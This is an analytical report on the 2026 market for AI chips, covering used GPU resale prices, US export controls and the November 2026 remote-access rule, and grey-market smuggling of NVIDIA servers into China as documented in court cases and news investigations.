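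The asking price comes to about $19,700 per H100e, no lower than Philpot's price for used H100 servers, and the A100s would use twice the electricity for the same computing power. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) estimates that the chips are worth about $24 million and the main components together about $28.1 million. The rest of the price covers the racks, cooling, power supplies and networking. It may also include a premium for buying a complete system, and the seller may be asking more than buyers will pay.

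### What used chips cost, and how many change hands

Published resale prices disagree widely. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the dealer Standard Mobile Company, describes a collapse, with A100s that cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 trading at $2,800 to $4,500 by April 2026. In the same month, Barkr reported A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 and put its index of resale prices at a record 118.2 for March 2026 (July 2024 = 100).

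| Chip | Price per chip | Source and date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB, SXM | From $2,500 | IntuitionLabs, August 2026 | Forum comment |
| A100, version not given | $2,800–4,500 | Standard Mobile Company, April 2026 | Dealer's estimate |
| A100 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange, via IntuitionLabs, third quarter of 2026 | Range based on quotes |
| A100, version not given | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr, April 2026 | Valuation firm's estimate |
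| A100 80 GB, PCIe | $18,900 | Philpot, early 2026 | Highest asking price |
| H100, version not given | $15,000–20,000 | ReluTech, 2026 | Dealer's estimate |
| H100, PCIe | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange, via IntuitionLabs, third quarter of 2026 | Range based on quotes |
| H100, SXM | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange, via IntuitionLabs, third quarter of 2026 | Range based on quotes |
| H100 80 GB | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr, April 2026 | Valuation firm's estimate |

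None of these figures is a record of completed sales that outsiders can check. Asking prices tend to be too high because overpriced chips stay listed, and Philpot says private deals can be much cheaper. Stoa, another marketplace, shows an 80 GB A100 at $9,490 and an H100 SXM at $25,860 on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*, but labels these prices illustrative. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) conclude in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that lenders have no good reference for what a GPU will be worth later.

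The H100 prices fall within a factor of two, while the highest A100 price is more than seven times the lowest. Much of the A100 spread is probably due to differences between versions, which have 40 or 80 GB of memory and come in PCIe or SXM form. Few buyers can use a loose 40 GB SXM module, so its price is a poor guide to the price of an 80 GB card.

*Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reports September estimates from Silicon Data that the A100 had fallen to about 25% of its launch price and the H100 had kept more than half, while the B200 was selling for 158% of its launch price. If the A100's launch price was $10,000 to $15,000, then 25% is $2,500 to $3,750. That is close to the dealer's "collapse" price and far below Compute Exchange's range, even though Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange. The two companies may be pricing different versions of the chip,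 but the gap is large enough that a single A100 price is a poor guide to the chip's resale value.

Barkr's index is designed to avoid this problem. It uses a regression that separates the price of each model from the general movement of prices over time. A simple version would be:

log(price) = model effect + month effect

The model effect accounts for price differences between models, such as an H200 costing more than an A100, and the index follows the month effect. A reading of 118.2 means that a given model cost about 18% more in March 2026 than in July 2024. This is consistent with the H100 having fallen by a quarter or more from its peak of over $40,000, because that peak came in late 2023, before the index begins. But the data combine public listings with Barkr's own transactions in unknown proportions, and Barkr, which insures its valuations for lenders, benefits if chips look like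 safe collateral.

Barkr also claims that resale prices no longer follow rents, citing H100 rents that were 60% to 70% below their 2024 peak while the index was at a record. This is doubtful because the index's largest monthly rise, 7.65%, came in March 2026, when rents were rising too. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. The shortage of new chips could easily explain both increases.

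Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips resold each year. Standard Mobile Company values the chips displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion but gives no source. At $5,000 to $20,000 each, that would be 210,000 to 840,000 chips, though some might not find a buyer. Company accounts don't help much. IntuitionLabs notes that Amazon disclosed that it had retired some servers early in 2024, but not whether they held AI chips or whether it sold them. No public figures show what share of retired chips owners resell, reuse or scrap, or how often resold chips fail.

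### Whether the value cascade holds

NVIDIA answers doubts about the lifespan of its chips by saying that old ones are moved to other work. In this *value cascade*, chips go from training to serving live requests, and then to batch work (jobs that can wait). theCUBE Research, SiliconANGLE Media's research arm, describes a six-year version, and Barkr says the A100 has followed this path since 2021. But the order is not fixed. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that some large models run best on the newest 72-chip racks, while H100s can be the best value for training.

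A chip can move down the cascade within its first owner's data centre, but NVIDIA's argument also relies on other data centres buying used chips. Kshirsagar rejected that part of the argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025). He argued that three things would have to be true for resale to justify writing chips off over five or six years.

Reselling used chips would require enough buyers. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was above $115 billion a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that size. Most companies rent computing power, and those with the electricity and cooling to run used servers are largely the companies that would be selling them.

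New supply would also have to arrive slowly enough for buyers at each level to absorb the old chips. Kshirsagar compared this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25% to 30% of their value a year. He expected each new NVIDIA generation to act like a price cut on the previous one.

Finally, rents would have to stay firm, because renting an old chip is the main alternative to buying one. Kshirsagar thought that owners were earning little more than their operating costs at the low rents of late 2025.

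The rental evidence contradicts Kshirsagar. Even at those rents, and with the costs assumed earlier, the H100 and A100 both earned more than twice their break-even amount. *Compute is revenue*, a June 2026 research note from the bank UOB, reports that rents then rose for the A100, H100 and B200. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. Kshirsagar also expected Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomic at any rent where power is scarce, because he estimated that Blackwell was about 25 times as efficient as older chips. But Philpot gives 25 times as the upper limit for particular inference jobs, and at September's rents a new B200 earned only slightly more per kilowatt than an H100.

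The expected surge in used chips had not arrived by late 2026, largely because owners kept their chips. SemiAnalysis reported that AI laboratories were renewing their H100 and H200 clusters and that most providers had no such chips coming off contract. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive and old ones more attractive. Some dealers say the wave of retirements has begun, but the wider disposal industry is still waiting for it. Li expected the first real wave to come in stages between 2026 and 2029. Daoud (2026), in *$60 billion in AI servers will create an ITAD challenge*, expected large numbers around 2029 to 2031, and an industry executive told Lane (2026) in August that nobody could predict the date. It is therefore too early to tell whether Kshirsagar's warning about supply was right. The chips sold during the boom of 2025 and 2026 far outnumber the A100s and H100s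 now on resale sites, and most have yet to reach the age at which owners replace them.

His doubts about the number of buyers are the hardest to dismiss. Compute Exchange's requests show interest in used chips, and the difficulty of renting even 64 H100s in spring 2026 shows strong demand for their computing power. But many of the customers who want that power are unlikely to buy servers. Nishball and colleagues found that companies serving AI models refuse to commit to renting for more than a year. In most of the cascade visible in 2026, owners kept their racks and gave them new work or new customers. This reuse suggests the chips have a long working life, but it doesn't show that an owner who had to sell a large fleet would get a good price.

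NVIDIA may be reducing demand for used chips. According to Nishball and colleagues, NVIDIA began guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum rental income in mid-2026 so that they could borrow money to buy new chips. Small clouds are the main buyers of used chips, but they have less reason to buy them if they can finance new ones.

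## What export rules let restricted buyers buy or rent

The US government decides which AI chips American companies may sell to Chinese companies, and the Chinese government limits what its companies may import. Chinese companies could get around both limits by renting chips abroad until November 2026, when a new US rule restricted that too.

### From the A100 to the H20

On 7 October 2022 the US stopped companies such as NVIDIA and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. The Washington think tank CSIS called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The controls applied only to chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. NVIDIA therefore made the A800 and H800, lawful substitutes for the A100 and H100 with slower links and almost the same arithmetic speed. Chinese companies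 bought them for about a year.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later review, found two mistakes in the 2022 rule. Officials relied too heavily on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. They also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips, an approach that is inefficient but works.

The October 2023 revision corrected the first mistake. It dropped link speed as a test for restricted chips, according to *Access Alert*, a briefing from the consultancy Access Partnership. Under the revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some slower chips with high performance for their area. The A800, at 624 × 8 = 4,992, was over the limit. NVIDIA then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, less than half the limit, and with high memory bandwidth, which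 the rule did not restrict.

The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful NVIDIA sales to China, which rely on Epoch AI's data.

| When sold | Chip | H100e per chip | Estimated number sold | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 0.32 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 0.32 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 1 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
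| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because NVIDIA sold that chip worldwide but made the other three for China. Even counting only arithmetic speed, the H20s added slightly more computing power than all the earlier chips combined. The 2023 rule limited training far more than inference, the work of running finished models. ChinaTalk rates an H20 as arguably better than an H100 for inference, and for that work the H20s may have been worth more than a million H100s.

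In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and sales stopped. In July it told NVIDIA that it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Few sales followed, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and Beijing's import limits

In December 2025 President Trump said that the US would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20. A month later, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the Bureau of Industry and Security's presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and made memory bandwidth a criterion alongside TPP.

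The bureau set out the licence conditions in the Federal Register. Sales to China must not divert manufacturing capacity from chips for US customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. NVIDIA had to send the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

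Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July 2026 more Chinese companies had permission to buy H200 chips, but almost none had arrived. By then, the Chinese government was responsible for much of the delay. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. James linked these limits to China's push for semiconductor independence.

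In late August, NVIDIA was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

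If the sales were mostly H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought roughly 60,000 to 96,000 chips. Those chips, delivered in a single quarter, would have about a third of the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s sold before April 2025. Complete servers would cost more per chip.

### Why renting abroad was lawful

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that US export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where they could not have shipped them.

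A Chinese company could not avoid the export rules by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the rules already covered overseas subsidiaries and that lawyers regarded US guidance on the subject in mid-2026 as a clarification. But the subsidiary could rent B200s from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully.

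ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for all the foreign chips they had lawfully bought. Much of this capacity was in South-East Asia. The largest unknown was the size of a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to Chinese developers using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cited it as a reason to doubt that they could. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre, and the user needs to send only the training data and instructions. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad matter more.

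US politicians had tried to restrict rented compute before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took limited steps to do so in January 2025, but the Trump administration suspended it before it came into effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled chips (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). Industry groups and foreign governments have resisted such a broad power over an international service.

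### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US government acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts where advanced chips may be sent and who may use them.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports.

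Suppliers also need a licence if they know that an overseas data centre, wherever it is, will provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people.

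The rule controls the supply of chips for remote access, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes it as treating remote access itself as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the rule also covers a later change of use. A data centre that bought chips for Japanese customers would need a licence before turning a large cluster over to a Chinese customer.

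The following examples apply the published terms and assume that the data centres are not linked to others.

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports B300s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company sends B300s to its own data centre in Malaysia for US customers | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| The same US company rents 5,000 of those B300s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
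| A Japanese neocloud rents 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No, because this is below the threshold |
| A Japanese neocloud runs 5,000 H100s for a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No, because recommender systems are exempt |

#### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing this by the H100's unrounded TPP of 15,832 gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

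A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit.

The B300 needs more care. When a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest value. The format makes little difference for most chips, but NVIDIA made the B300 unusually fast at 4 bits, with up to 15,000 trillion dense operations per second:

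15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

The B300 is slightly slower in eight-chip servers, where the limit is about 222 chips. Calculating the limit from its 8-bit speed of 4,500 to 5,000 would give 300 to 333 chips, which is too high.

These are small clusters by the standards of AI developers. The 757 H100s are less than a twentieth of the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3, and 200 B300s fit in 25 servers. But a trillion-parameter model fits on 13 H100s, so 757 could hold dozens of copies. The threshold is therefore much better at preventing large training runs than at preventing a company from serving a finished model to a modest number of users.

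Splitting a big cluster across several buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings work together. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites to serve users, but connecting those sites for one training run would probably make them count as a single data centre.

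#### Existing services and legal objections

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This suggests that the government's main leverage over installed chips is that it can deny the operator new ones. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

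The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". If those deployments had already needed licences, operators could face penalties for arrangements that the bureau's 2009 and 2014 advice appeared to allow. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027.

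The bureau's authority to issue the rule could also be challenged. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argued that existing controls did not clearly reach rented computing power and that Congress should settle the matter. The bureau relies on a power it already exercises, regulating the supply of chips for a particular use, but this power is harder to apply to chips that are not being moved. The bureau also issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

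#### How suppliers and China reacted

Some sellers of NVIDIA chips soon went further than the rule required. By 26 November they were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. NVIDIA had earlier limited such rentals to half of a customer's GPUs. A Chinese company may therefore struggle to rent even the 757 H100s that the rule allows.

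The reaction also pushed new chips onto the secondary market. Stan reported that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that B300 rents had fallen about 7% in a month. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in South-East Asia they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled. That figure covers only the first two weeks, and some of the delayed projects may find other customers or obtain licences.

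China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### What Chinese companies can still get

Chinese companies can keep using the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s they already own. The January 2026 policy still gives them a way to buy newer foreign chips, but NVIDIA is not currently shipping any. AMD is another possible supplier. ChinaTalk counted 32,500 AMD MI308X chips sold in China and mentioned pending orders for the faster MI325X.

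Remote access is much harder to replace with small, separate clusters. Keeping all of the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres with 757 H100s each. Companies with larger needs can apply for licences or use the exemption for recommender systems. The exemption could be valuable to a company such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. Outsiders may struggle to check that a cluster exempt for this reason never trains other models.

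Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the US are not exported, so controls on exports and foreign transfers do not cover them. Relying on this gap is risky for a Chinese developer, though, because Congress could close it and American suppliers may refuse the business.

Chinese-made chips carry less political risk. In the same 2026 count, ChinaTalk estimated domestic supply at about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three quarters of this, with roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, had sold about 470,000 much weaker chips, equivalent to about 70,500 H100e. These totals assume the published specifications are accurate.

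Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it. In December 2024 the US added HBM to its export controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. Huawei's 910C needs eight stacks, so a million stacks are enough for only 125,000 chips. SemiAnalysis concluded in 2025 that HBM was the main constraint on Huawei's production. Chinese memory companies are developing their own HBM, which could loosen the constraint.

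Manufacturing the processors is difficult too. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone showed in September 2023 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, well beyond the level US controls aimed to prevent, according to CSIS. Chinese designers are also less likely to get help from foreign factories. The November rule narrows the ways a foundry or chip packager can show that an advanced chip for such a designer is not a restricted AI chip.

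### The argument over selling older chips

Supporters of sales believe that a Chinese company using NVIDIA chips is better for the US than one using Huawei's. Developers who use NVIDIA hardware write their programs for its software, so switching suppliers takes time and money. NVIDIA can also spend its Chinese revenue on research, while lost sales give Huawei more money and experience. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

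Opponents of chip sales to China want to withhold computing power because Chinese developers are short of it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The H200 is a generation behind those chips, so the dispute is partly about whether that makes it safe to sell.

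The generation gap is a weak safeguard, because a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. An H200 server draws about as much power as an H100 server. At the electricity price assumed earlier, an H200 costs about 15 cents an hour to power, while a B200 costs about 9 cents for the same amount of arithmetic. The older chip therefore adds about 6 cents an hour in electricity, or about 2% of the September 2026 H100 rent of $3.28. More chips also need more space and networking, and they are harder to use together in one large training run. But these drawbacks seem acceptable to a company that cannot get enough computing power at any price.

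Limiting quantity is a much stronger safeguard. If ByteDance and Tencent each acquired 100,000 H200s, together they would gain 200,000 H100e. That is almost as much arithmetic capacity as all 1.5 million H20s, and about 40% of the capacity of every Ascend 910C in ChinaTalk's count. A rule allowing a few thousand H200s would therefore have very different effects from one allowing hundreds of thousands.

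The case for selling is stronger if imported chips replace Chinese ones, because Huawei then loses customers and China gains little computing power. But if Huawei can already sell every chip that its memory supply allows it to make, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total. The memory shortage makes this more likely in the near term. So do Beijing's import limits, because a government that approves foreign chips case by case can admit enough to fill a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for local suppliers.

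H20 sales are a partial test of whether selling chips to China holds Huawei back. Huawei began producing the 910B and 910C in volume in early 2024, when Chinese companies could buy as many H20s as NVIDIA would sell them. Open sales did not keep Huawei out of the market, but they may have slowed it down. James's description of Chinese chips cornering the market in 2026, after more than a year with few NVIDIA sales, is consistent with that, but also with the view that Huawei would have grown anyway with government support.

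On balance, the opponents have the better evidence about the next few years, when each large shipment would add computing power that China could not easily make. The supporters' argument depends on what developers and chipmakers will do over a longer period, and there is little data on how many Chinese developers would stay with NVIDIA if they had a good local alternative. The November rule also makes the decision matter more. When Chinese companies could rent B300s in Malaysia, refusing to sell them H200s made relatively little difference. If the rule works, licensed H200s will be one of the few ways left to add foreign computing power on a large scale.

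## How restricted chips reach the grey market and what they cost there

The US has never licensed Blackwell chips for sale to China, so a Chinese company that wants them in its own building has to buy them on the grey market. Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from criminal cases, Chinese loan and procurement records, and reporters who ask vendors for prices.

### From an authorised seller to a Chinese broker

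The known cases follow a similar pattern. A company outside China orders servers from an authorised seller and says it will use them itself. The servers go to a third country, often in South-East Asia, and then on to Hong Kong or mainland China with their destination misstated. Brokers in China sell them to the final users. These sales are not illegal in China, and vendors make them fairly openly.

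Some of the trade moves in small lots. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server.

Larger orders can fail at the first stage. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men whom US authorities accuse of ordering 750 servers for $170 million on behalf of false buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also fell through. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a group got 400 A100s to China before law enforcement disrupted two further attempts with newer chips. Such cases are a poor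 guide to how often smuggling succeeds because they leave out schemes that were never detected.

### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men directed a South-East Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. It also alleges that Company-1 claimed to be the user, although the brokers' real customers were in China.

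Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, and they held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say the group also staged thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to inspect after the real servers had left for China.

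The $2.5 billion figure is the value of everything Company-1 bought, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled goods. The US Department of Justice specifically says that at least $510 million worth went to China, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may have gone there too, but the department gave no total.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea leaves very little doubt that servers reached China through this scheme, but it doesn't establish what the other two defendants did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court.

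Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and added in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

On 8 December, prosecutors added a third man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case against Liaw and Chang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), which also says that some of the servers were for the company Megaspeed and its customers. Shao, a Chinese national, allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The indictment also alleges that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has tested these newer claims.

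### Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres from Singapore. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

A *Financial Times* investigation, summarised in iNews24's *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (2026), traced where Megaspeed's hardware came from. The US blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its American affiliate, Aivres, which could still buy from NVIDIA. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of goods from Aivres in the year from December 2024. C4ADS also puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion, but for all of 2022 to 2025. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the purchases fell within that one year.

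The newspaper's sources said that many of the chips Megaspeed imported into Malaysia went on to China. The size of the imports isn't proof of smuggling, because Megaspeed had data centres in the region to fill. US officials who inspected one of its Malaysian sites in late 2024 found advanced chips still in their boxes, which they took as a sign of diversion. The investigation also tied a senior figure in Cambodia's Prince Group to the smuggling, which the group denies.

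Stronger evidence came from Chinese loan records in November and December 2026, in reports on sites linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg's first article described a network of Chinese companies around her.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre (The Business Times, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*). One company had pledged equipment as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), including a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of NVIDIA's B300-generation chips. Another had described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. The rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, and Jensen Huang had once said such systems were too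 big to smuggle.

The *New York Times* then found nearly 400 restricted servers at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most held H100s or H200s and 28 held Blackwell chips, according to the article, which The Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The US now allows licensed H200 exports, but many of the loan filings predate that decision.

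NVIDIA's name doesn't appear in the loan filings. Reporters took the serial numbers that borrowers had listed and looked them up on the websites of the server makers, Supermicro and Gigabyte. This is much better evidence than an anonymous source, since a lender has a direct interest in whether its collateral exists. But it doesn't show how the servers got to China, and a family connection doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied them. Supermicro said it does no business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

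NVIDIA says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025. Jensen Huang told Congress on 1 December that NVIDIA had obeyed the export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. How much that assurance means depends on how thoroughly NVIDIA checked its customers. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the chips' location, which suggests it now considers its earlier checks too weak.

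NVIDIA has also played down smuggling as a whole, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in response to a report of B300s inside a state-owned network (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). The cases above don't show whether this is true, because it is a claim about the total number of smuggled chips.

### What vendors ask

In November 2026 Joshua Yang of the *Washington Post* found vendors in China quoting $3.0 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s. The same server cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the US and had cost about $2 million in Shenzhen two months earlier. These are asking prices, and the newspaper could not authenticate the hardware.

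| Hardware | Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips bought by universities | July 2025 to January 2026 | About $30,000 per chip | Unknown, models not separated | Average from procurement records |
| A100 server | June 2026 | Up to $82,000 | 1.1–1.5, if it holds eight 80 GB chips | Highest reported price |
| B300 server, eight chips | September 2026 | About $2 million | 3.3–4 | Vendors' price |
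| B300 server, eight chips | November 2026 | $3.0–3.4 million | 5–6.8 | Asking prices |
| B300 server | December 2026 | $4–5 million | Unknown, basis not clear | Valuation in a report on Taiwanese indictments |

The A100 multiple compares the server's price with Compute Exchange's price for eight loose chips. The figure in the last row comes from Morales (2026), *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*. That figure is far above the US price, so it may be what the servers would have sold for in China.

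Earlier grey-market prices were roughly 1.5 to 2 times the US price, which would be $750,000 to $1.2 million for this B300 server. The November quotes are about three times that range. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts them at five to six times the US price.

The $14 million Shanghai loan offers a rough check, because a lender paid it out. At US server prices, the 72 B300s in the GB300 rack would cost $4.5 million to $5.4 million. The loan was about three times that, so if the rack was most of the collateral, the lender must have expected it to sell for or earn far more than the US price. At the vendors' November prices, the rack would be worth $27 million to $31 million. The loan would then be about half the rack's value, which would be unremarkable, but the borrower may have pledged other equipment too.

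### Why the price is so high

A smuggler has to recover the cost of the shipments that don't arrive. Ignoring transport and fees, the lowest price at which the trade breaks even is

purchase price ÷ (1 − share of shipments lost)

Morales reports that the authorities caught 56 B300 servers while 74 got through, a loss of 43%. At that rate, a server that costs $550,000 would have to sell for about $970,000 to break even. Losses alone would justify a price of $3.2 million only if smugglers lost 83% of the servers they bought. The Japanese route had a higher loss rate, with 56 of 64 servers (88%) intercepted, but nobody would enter the business expecting to lose that many.

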